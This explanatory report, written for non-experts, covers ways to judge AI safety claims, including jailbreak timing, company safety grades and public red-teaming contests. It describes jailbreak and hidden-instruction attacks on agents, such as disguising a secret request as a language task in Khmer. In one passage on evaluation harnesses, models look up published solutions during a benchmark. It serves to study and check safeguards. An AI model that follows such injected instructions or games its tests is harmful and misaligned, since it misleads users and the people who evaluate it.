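A model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person, is a measure of ability rather than safety. A model that can complete a week's work in software could also complete a week's work in hacking. The horizon helps non-experts check claims that a model isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous, and a rising horizon is a reason to ask for fresh evidence for such claims.

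### The time it takes to break a safeguard

One partial measure of a model's safety is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to answer nearly everything in a category it is supposed to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert work on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

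Safe makers have used this kind of measure for decades. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack on its door with hand tools and portable power tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes, and TXTL-60 means an hour against tools, torches and explosives. UL's technicians study the blueprints beforehand, and only the time they spend working on the safe counts. Safe makers don't promise that a safe can't be opened, so a shop owner chooses one that should last until someone responds to the alarm.

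Seven hours is long compared with the times for safes, but a jailbreak is easier to reuse than a burglar's work on a safe. The burglar must do the work again on the next safe, while a jailbreak is text that can be posted online, so the next attacker only has to paste it. On the other hand, an AI company that learns of a jailbreak can often block it for every user at once, while a safe maker can't strengthen the safes it has already sold. A reader would therefore want to know both how long the first jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the company finds and fixes it.

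An AI company's monitoring can work like an alarm. Someone who spends seven hours sending suspicious requests may lose their account long before they succeed. A reporter could ask whether the testers faced the same monitoring and bans as ordinary users.

UL also fixes the tools and the rules, whereas the time to a jailbreak depends on who is trying. A jailbreak that took a government's best specialists seven hours might take an amateur weeks, and might take the same specialists less time a year later with better methods. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse. The institute found that protection varies greatly between models and types of request, so the result for biology doesn't carry over to fraud, for example.

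### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes letter grades for AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

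These grades are easy to read, but it is less clear what a C+ means. Unlike a hygiene inspector, who visits the kitchen, the panel works mostly from what companies have written about themselves. The institute also has strong views of its own, having organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Those views don't make the grades wrong, but they are a reason to look at the panel's names and reasons, which are published. The overall grade also averages very different things. No company got better than a D in existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that exceeds human abilities. That grade is more relevant than the C+ to someone who most fears losing control of AI.

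The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores companies only on what they disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. In 2025 the average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models. No developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a benchmark score misleading, because the model may have seen the answers.

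The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop came from the index itself, because the academics had changed some indicators and added companies that disclose little. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a fall of 9 points in a weighted average for flagship developers. Companies became less open by either measure, but a headline with the larger drop would exaggerate the change.

A point on this index means that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure was true or the news was good. A company that fully described a dangerous model would score well.

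| Measure | Unit and denominator | Measurer | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Human hours, at 50% success | METR | Train on the public tasks, about 15% of the total |
| Time to break safeguards | Expert hours per jailbreak | UK AI Security Institute | Protect only the categories the institute tests |
| AI Safety Index | Letter grade from 35 indicators | Panel chosen by a campaigning nonprofit | Publish better policies without following them |
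| Transparency Index | Points out of 100 | Academics | Disclose easy items and withhold awkward ones |

All four measures come from people outside the AI companies, unlike most figures in a system card, but none of them shows how often a model harms someone.

### What one number can hide

A company can truthfully report that a safeguard works 99% of the time even if the safeguard is unlikely to stop an attacker who can try many times. If the safeguard fails in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it holds 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and after 500 attempts the chance is over 99%.

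The effect of repeated attempts also depends on whether the safeguard's failures are independent. If it always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the others, an attacker gains nothing by repeating one request 100 times. They would have to vary the wording, which attackers do. A reader who sees a failure rate per attempt should ask how many attempts a determined person could make, and whether anything would stop them after several tries.

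Requiring a model to answer correctly every time lowers scores on ordinary questions too. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and its mistakes are random. The chance that it gets the same question right ten times in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

For safety, a model's worst answer usually matters more than its typical one. A model that scores 97% on a single try might miss the same 3% of questions every time, or it might make mistakes at random. If it always missed the same questions, asking again would make no difference, but a user could learn which topics to avoid. Users can't avoid random mistakes this way, and they can't tell from the score alone which kind of model they have.

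Comparing two rates can mislead even more than a single rate. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2025), Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the researchers measured different things under the same name. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the paper's finding that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences."

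An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets. If attack A works on 1% of tries and attack B works on 5%, a team that gives A 100 tries at each request and counts any success will report a rate of about 63%. A team that gives B one try at each request will report about 5%. A will appear more than 12 times as effective as B, although it is a fifth as effective per try.

The requests matter too, since some test sets include questions whose answers would hardly harm anyone. The judge, which is usually another AI model, also affects the result. If it wrongly marks 10% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed 10% of the time. If a company announces that attacks on its new model succeed half as often as attacks on its old one, a journalist can ask whether the requests, the number of tries and the judge were the same for both, and the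 company should be able to answer in one sentence.

### Whether experts should have to use simple terms

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the statistician above) has argued that demanding simple measures does damage, even if people read them carefully. *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) argues that experts have trained for years to notice things other people can't, so some of their best reasons won't make sense to outsiders. If the public requires experts to justify what they do in terms everyone understands, experts can't use those reasons.

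Experts can respond by acting on their real reasons and inventing others for the public, which is dishonest. Or they can limit themselves to actions they can justify to outsiders. Nguyen thinks this is worse in one respect, because they stop using the expertise that made them worth consulting. Over time they may come to care about the public measure for its own sake. One of his examples is rating charities by how little they spend on overhead. Donors understand that figure easily, but a charity that hires someone to find out whether its programs work will look worse by this measure.

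Nguyen accepts that public scrutiny of experts catches corruption and bias. He compares it to surveillance because surveillance also catches wrongdoing but does harm in the process. He argues that we can't have the full benefit of both scrutiny and expertise.

The time horizon gives his argument some support. Software can score METR's original tasks, which makes the results easy to check but excludes work that takes judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. This result is better evidence of whether AI can replace researchers than another doubling on coding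 tasks would be. But a non-expert can't check it and has to take METR's word for what makes an evaluation useful.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill shares much of Nguyen's suspicion. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she complained that public bodies choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that professionals then work to meet the indicators. She also doubted that publishing more information makes people more trusting, or gives them reason to be. In her view, deception is what destroys trust, and an organization can publish a great deal and still deceive people.

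But O'Neill thinks the answer is better disclosure. People need information they can assess so that they can trust those who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand and refuse to trust the rest. A 2012 Royal Society report on open science, which O'Neill helped write, called this standard "intelligent openness" and said information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. A 200-page system card on a public website is accessible, but it is assessable only if readers can test its claims or judge the people who wrote it.

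This partly answers Nguyen, because judging whether experts are honest doesn't require them to work in terms the public understands. A safety researcher who has read thousands of transcripts may have a well-founded worry that no metric captures. The researcher can say so, explain what would change their mind, and disclose who pays them. Nguyen could reply that outsiders will still prefer the expert with a simple number, and he would often be right. His objection is strongest when a measure becomes a target. If an AI company paid its safety team according to how many hours the model withstood a jailbreak test, the team would have an incentive to neglect everything the test didn't measure.

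O'Neill's approach works better when the measure comes from work experts would do anyway. For example, the UK institute's red-teamers choose how to attack a model, and someone records how long the attack takes.

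## Tests carried out by the public and by journalists

Anyone with a chatbot account can gather evidence about how the chatbot behaves. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight AI models misbehave. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public assessment of its kind. Governments, security companies, broadcasters and campaign groups have since run many more tests. Most are direct checks, because the tester sees the model fail.

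### How a public red-teaming exercise works

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran an exercise in late 2024 to find cultural stereotypes in AI models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the procedure:

1. *Recruitment.* Research institutes in nine Asian countries helped to choose 54 testers for an event in Singapore. Most were experts in language or culture, not AI. Another 308 people took part online.
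2. *Access.* The testers reached four developers' models through a website that hid the models behind codenames, so a tester's opinion of a company couldn't affect the result.
3. *Tasks.* Testers looked for bias about gender, region, race or religion, and wealth. They had to write as ordinary users would, for example as someone asking how to tell the boss about doubts over a new coworker who may soon be pregnant.
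4. *Logging.* The website stored the conversations. A tester who thought a model had failed flagged the answer and wrote down why.
5. *Judging.* Trained annotators followed a written guide to decide whether each flagged answer was harmful. Testers earned more points if they needed fewer prompts.
6. *Publication.* IMDA published the totals, examples, the instructions to testers and annotators, and a list of limitations.

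Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers flagged in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged online, so they rejected about 40% both times. IMDA found judging the flagged answers the hardest part of the project, because people disagreed about what counts as bias. For example, one tester flagged a model for suggesting cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man who was looking for a partner, which may be sensible advice.

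Some prompts also forced the model to choose between two groups. A model that picks one may be biased, or it may pick whichever is listed first. IMDA suggests reversing the order to see if the answer changes, a check anyone can do.

Organizers can avoid such arguments by hiding a secret in the system and asking testers to extract it. IMDA (2026) describes a second exercise, held that January, in which each tester had to find a different string of text, which left no doubt about whether a tester had succeeded. But this method works only for failures that organizers can define exactly, such as leaking a password, and not for bad advice.

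### The main exercises

The DEF CON event lasted two and a half days. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The tasks required no coding. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Participants held 17,469 conversations, according to the *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

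The later report on the findings disclosed that it had authors from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, and that the event's partners saw it before publication (OODA Loop, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*).

In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a pilot exercise open to any adult living in the country. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers picked testers for an in-person event that October from the 30 highest scorers. The paper describes the design of both events but gives no success rates. Wired reported in August 2025 that the October testers had found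 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but NIST never published its report on the findings.

The largest exercises have been online contests with cash prizes. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs them, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants attacked AI agents for a total of $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

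A later Gray Swan contest focused on hidden instructions, which an attacker puts in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. Most attacks counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the contest, including Anthropic, but the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

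| Exercise | Testers | Result | What the organizers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | Report of findings |
| NIST pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 | No success rates | Description of the design |
| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 in person, 308 online | 3,222 failures accepted out of 5,313 flagged | Method, totals and examples |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts | Paper with success rates |
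| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 | Success in 22% to 59% of attempts, depending on attack and language | Method, rates and examples |
| Hidden-instruction contest, March 2026 paper | 464 | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts | Test software and 95 attacks |

A headline could report very different success rates for the same contest, depending on how attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes in the hidden-instruction contest are 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted for judging. The paper on the 2025 contest gives an average success rate of 12.7%, but dividing its successes by its attempts gives 3.4%, so the average must rest on a different count or weighting of attempts.

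The number of testers can also mislead. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that drew 504 registrations, but only 217 people attempted a task. About 98% of those people solved the first task and 34% solved the last.

### What the specialists had missed

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team may look only for harms the company has already listed, and may lack people from the places where the product will be used. This is plausible, but none of the exercises in the table gave specialists and the public the same tasks to compare what each group found.

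In a second DEF CON challenge, in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that participants had to find flaws that the model card didn't mention. According to *To Err Is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024), the developer's own staff judged the reports and paid for those that showed its documentation needed correcting. The paid reports therefore identified flaws that the developer had left out of its documentation, though it may have known about some of them already.

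The Singapore exercises found weaknesses that testing in English would miss. In January 2026, testers from 14 countries attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language. A team from Cambodia disguised a request for a secret as a language task. The application blocked the English version and gave up the secret in Khmer. IMDA sorted all the attacks into four groups:

| How the attack worked | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
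|---|---|---|
| Using differences between languages and dialects | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual characters or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The regional versions did much worse than the English ones against one kind of attack and somewhat worse against another, but better against the third, so safeguards were not consistently weaker outside English. Testers may also be more inventive in a language they grew up with. It also helps to compare the figures with the descriptions beside them. IMDA writes that the English applications could effectively identify what users intended in the first kind of attack, but those attacks succeeded against them nearly half the time.

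Many of these testers worked in AI or cybersecurity, and all of them had training beforehand. Dziemian and colleagues think a few highly skilled contestants also had a disproportionate effect on the results of the online contests. Crowds seem most useful for finding faults that take knowledge of a language or way of life to notice, and less useful for getting through strong defenses.

### Adults posing as teenagers

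Journalists and campaigners can test a product without an invitation from the company that makes it. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT for the report *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025. They also collected 1,200 answers to 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the answers harmful. The group had chosen the prompts to look for harmful answers, so the figure doesn't mean that half of what ChatGPT told teenagers was harmful.

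OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes sensitive situations. It introduced parental controls the next month, but the parents of a teenager who had died had sued the company in the meantime, so the change can't be attributed to the test alone.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran a larger test in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The institute had already tested teen accounts in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk."

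Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But it did not refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that some of these conversations lasted an hour.

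A sound test of only a dozen accounts is enough to show a serious problem. If 13 accounts produce no alerts, testers can rule out an alert rate above about 21% with 95% confidence.

OpenAI disputed the test, telling Axios that much of it took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on a user's history, not on how serious a message is. But accounts that old had also had time to finish linking, so the results fit both explanations. Someone could settle this by linking a new account, waiting two days and repeating the conversation.

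The two sides also disagreed about crisis referrals. OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18. That could be true even if ChatGPT still failed to give it in a quarter of the cases where it was needed, because the company didn't say in its statement how many users should have been shown a hotline.

Testers who had registered as adults told ChatGPT they were 13, but it never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI replied that it deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age. In Fried's account, the company mentioned no changes to this design.

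The institute discloses that AI companies, including some whose products it reviews, provide part of its funding, and says that it alone controls its results. Companies also run tests like these on each other. Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teen accounts to send high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

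### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The best-documented test by journalists is about accuracy and is reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, most of them EBU members. The broadcasters put 30 questions that their audiences had asked, such as how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similar effect on sourcing, context or the separation of fact from opinion.

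The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states in its headline that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. This overstates the finding, because the 45% also counts sourcing problems, such as giving no direct source. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations.

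Gemini ranked worst by far, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, almost entirely because of its sourcing. But it did best when journalists rated only factual accuracy, with significant errors in 94 of 675 answers (14%), compared with 135 of 678 (20%) for ChatGPT. The broadcasters published these counts in the appendix, so readers can calculate the error rates themselves.

Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for their audience, so they have a stake in the result. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favoring one company, but they could still have judged all four too harshly. However, the broadcasters hadn't chosen difficult questions, and editors checked every significant issue the journalists reported.

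Reuters asked the companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The BBC had done a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. Part of the drop may be due to the questions, since the second set probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures and asking for enforceable accountability from AI companies.

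### What a failure proves

One well-documented failure can disprove a claim that a system never fails, but companies seldom make such claims. OpenAI, for example, offers parents notifications "in limited high-risk situations," so a critic has to show both that the situation qualified and that no alert came.

One failure also doesn't show how often a system fails. In the hidden-instruction contest, attackers could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for one-step attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen in real life. The broadcasters' 45% is closer to the failure rate in ordinary use, but only for people who, like the testers, ask about the news and request a particular broadcaster's sources.

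Failing to break a system proves even less, because the participants may not have included anyone skilled enough or the prize may have been too small. Some dangers are also unsuitable for a public contest. A layperson who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon can't tell whether the instructions would work, and publishing them so that others could check would be dangerous.

Even a real failure may not convince anyone if the tester kept only a screenshot. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their browser and then take a picture of it. An honest screenshot may still leave out earlier messages in which the user asked the chatbot to play a part. For transferable evidence, a tester should keep:

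- the whole conversation, from the first message
- the date, the product, the model version if the product shows it, and the account's settings
- the number of attempts, including those in which nothing went wrong
- a copy on the company's own servers, such as a shared link to the conversation, which is harder to fake

The broadcasters started a new chat for each question, saved the answers and the links to their sources, and recorded the dates and the model versions where they could. ChatGPT's default model changed between the test and the report, so OpenAI could fairly say that the findings were about an old model. Because the broadcasters had kept these records, OpenAI could not fairly say that they had made the findings up.

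Someone who checks a result by repeating a prompt should repeat it more than once. In the Singapore exercise of 2026, the same prompt extracted a secret on some attempts but not others. If a prompt causes a failure one time in five, a company that tries it five times has about a 33% chance of seeing no failure (0.8⁵).

### Water in Flint and radiation around Fukushima

Ordinary people have produced measurements that officials eventually had to accept. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to stop lead from coming off the pipes. Residents complained, but officials insisted the water was safe. Federal rules required action if more than a tenth of sampled homes had lead levels above 15 parts per billion. The city reported 11 parts per billion on this measure for the first half of 2015, after the state had told it to leave out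 two of the 71 readings, which would have put it over the limit.

Residents and a Virginia Tech team led by the engineer Marc Edwards then did their own survey. In August 2015 the university sent 300 sampling kits, and residents handed them out, filled the bottles at their own taps and returned more than 250. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper and colleagues, 2018) reports that water in the worst tenth of the sampled homes contained at least 26.8 parts per billion of lead.

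The state disputed the findings at first. Several things made them hard to dismiss:

- Every home followed the same written instructions. Officials couldn't object to residents filling the bottles, because cities normally rely on residents to do that in official tests too.
- A university laboratory measured the lead, so nobody had to trust a resident's judgment of the water.
- The team published its methods and results.
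- A local pediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, found in medical records that the share of young children with high blood lead had roughly doubled, from 2.4% to 4.9%.

The homes weren't a random sample, since worried people are more likely to ask for a kit. But the official test was supposed to concentrate on homes at high risk, such as those with lead pipes, so it should have found more lead than a survey of volunteers. Pieper and colleagues estimate that a sample in which half the homes had lead pipes would have given a result of about 32 parts per billion. Flint went back to its old water supply in October 2015.

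Safecast began in Japan in March 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, when residents couldn't get detailed radiation readings for their streets. Its volunteers built detectors with GPS, fixed them to cars, and recorded a reading every five seconds as they drove. They have collected tens of millions of readings and put them all online for anyone to use. The group doesn't campaign for or against nuclear power, which makes it harder to accuse of selecting results to suit a cause.

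Volunteers assembled many of Safecast's detectors by hand, so there was reason to doubt the readings. Coletti and colleagues (2017) compared the readings with a US government aerial survey. The two sets closely matched on which places had more radiation, though the government's figures were generally higher. Safecast's map is therefore a good guide to where the radiation is worst, but a less certain one to the exact dose.

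Testers of chatbots can copy much of this by using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed procedure, publishing every result, and having someone else repeat part of the work. The laboratory is harder to replace, because a machine can measure lead in water but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. In Singapore, the judges rejected two in five of the testers' reports. A company can also change its model overnight, whereas a water sample stays the same.

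### Permission to test

Unlike the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions, a chatbot tester needs an account, which the company can close. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures and require accurate information at registration, so an adult who poses as a 13-year-old may be breaking the terms. Contestants in public red-teaming events have permission, but only for the models and tasks that the organizers and companies agreed on.

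*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies commit not to take legal action against good-faith testers or suspend their accounts for the research, as long as the testers follow set rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. The commitment on accounts matters more to most journalists, because a company is more likely to close an account than to go to court, and losing an account can end a project midway.

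The law offers some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against hacking. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it's unclear how far "security" research includes testing for racial bias or bad advice to teenagers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the rules against getting around digital locks. It reasoned that those rules weren't the main obstacle, since researchers were mostly worried about what companies might do to their accounts.

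Companies reasonably object that someone trying to misuse a model can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet testers so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. This would suit an academic who has months to work, but a reporter who needs to check a claim the same day would still have to open an ordinary account and risk the company closing it.

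## Evaluations that outsiders can rerun

A reporter with an ordinary account might send a chatbot a few dozen prompts in an afternoon. A company's evaluation may use thousands, with software to send them and score the answers. If the company publishes the software and the questions, a programmer outside the company can run the same evaluation and check whether they get the same score. Most non-experts would have to hire or persuade someone to do this, but anyone who doubts the result can ask another programmer to repeat it.

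### NASA's temperature program

Volunteers have already rerun the analysis behind one of the most disputed graphs in science. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies uses a program called GISTEMP to calculate a record of the world's temperature from weather-station readings. In August 2007 an outsider, Steve McIntyre, emailed the institute about an odd jump in some North American readings between 1999 and 2000. Staff traced it to a switch between two sources of US data, as Gavin Schmidt recounted in *1934 and all that* (2007). The mistake had changed the record of US temperatures after 2000 by 0.15°C, and people began demanding that the institute release the program.

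James Hansen, who had designed the analysis, released its code that September. He wrote in *"Peak Oil" Paper Revised and Temperature Analysis Code* (2007) that a colleague would have preferred to take a week or two to tidy it up. The program combined pieces written in several languages over decades. According to Jackson (2012), in *Clear Climate Code*, critics who had complained that the program was secret now complained that it had obvious bugs and wouldn't run.

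Nick Barnes, of the software consultancy Ravenbrook, and his colleague David Jones then rewrote the program in Python, a language that many beginners learn. Neither did this as a climate scientist. NASA had published a description of its method, but *Clear Climate Code and Data* (Jones, 2010) explains that the description wasn't enough to reproduce the numbers exactly. For example, when several stations had records of equal length, the order in which the program combined them changed the results very slightly, and only the code showed that order.

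By January 2010, the new version matched NASA's results exactly. One command ran the whole analysis, and another compared the output with a real NASA run. Barnes and Jones (2011), in *Clear Climate Code GISTEMP README for Release 0.6.1*, reported a running time of about 35 minutes on a rented computer.

The volunteers found several errors in NASA's program, but none that mattered. In one step, the program dropped hundredths of a degree Fahrenheit before rounding to the nearest tenth of a degree Celsius. NASA corrected this in August 2008 and credited the volunteers in a notice that the Open Knowledge Foundation quotes. NASA now uses an updated version of the volunteers' program, according to NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis*.

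It probably helped that the volunteers weren't adversarial. In *Project policies*, Barnes (2008) asked members to consult NASA before publicizing a suspected bug, and openly listed promoting his own company as one of the project's goals.

An exact match shows that NASA's program worked as described, apart from small bugs. It can't show that the method is right, since two programs that share a wrong assumption will produce the same wrong answer. It is also unclear how many doubters the rewrite persuaded. Easterbrook, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, credit the rewrite with improving trust in the science, but Barnes and Jones (2011), in *Clear Climate Code*, write only that they had "hopefully improved online discussion."

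GISTEMP was also much easier to rerun than most AI evaluations. Its weather records were public, and it gave the same result every time. An AI model usually runs on its developer's servers, may answer differently on each try, and can become unavailable when the developer replaces it.

### The parts of an evaluation harness

The software that puts tasks to a model and scores the results is an evaluation harness. An outsider who wants to repeat a score has to match seven things, and a change in any of them can move it:

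- *The task set.* Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, divided a benchmark of software-repair tasks by difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 80% of the 45 hardest tasks and about 95% of the rest.
- *The prompt wording.* *Augur* (2026) describes a model that had to choose one of five verdicts in each of 11 cases. It got 73% right with the prompt its developers had trained it on. With a more general prompt it invented verdicts of its own and got none right.
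- *The model version.* In one harness, DeepSeek's V4-Flash model passed 19 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, and its replacement, V4.1-Flash, passed 27. In another harness the two versions were almost level.
- *The sampling settings.* These control how much chance goes into choosing each word. Liu and Han cite a study that repeated one unchanged setup ten times and got scores up to 6 percentage points apart. Scores varied even at the setting meant to remove chance.
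- *The tools.* When Liu and Han let models use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published solution in 71% of attempts. The researchers threw those results away and cut off the web.
- *The number of attempts.* For tasks that involve using tools, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a success if any of five attempts works. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts would score 83% by that rule (1 − 0.7⁵).
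- *The scoring.* Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, audited the software that had graded his own experiment and found that several of his conclusions depended on it.

In 2023, differences in wording and scoring caused a public puzzle. Hugging Face ran a ranking of freely available models, and users noticed that LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Both scores came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran the test in three harnesses and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

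| Harness | How it picks the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's original code | The likeliest of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | Whatever the model writes next | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness | The likeliest full answer, letter and text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Three harnesses, the programs that run a test on a model, used the same questions but slightly different prompts. For example, only some put the word "Choices" before the answers. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B in two of the harnesses and lost in the third. Nobody had cheated, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, changed its harness to bring its scores into line with those of the original.

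### How much the harness matters now

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for agents, which take many steps and depend on the harness for their tools and memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the choice of harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, while six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. On a second benchmark, GPT-5 scored 46% in one harness and 12% in another.

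Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons rest on a single run, so part of a gap may be due to chance. They put seven models through three widely used harnesses and repeated many runs without changing anything. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) likewise found that changing the harness moved the average score by less than a point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27 points.

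Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. *InfoOrgBench* includes some models that are much weaker than others, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to models of similar ability. But Liu and Han's repeated runs are better evidence than single runs, and their results suggest that good harnesses usually agree to within a few points. A gap as large as GPT-5's can't be chance. It's more likely that one harness suited the model badly. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

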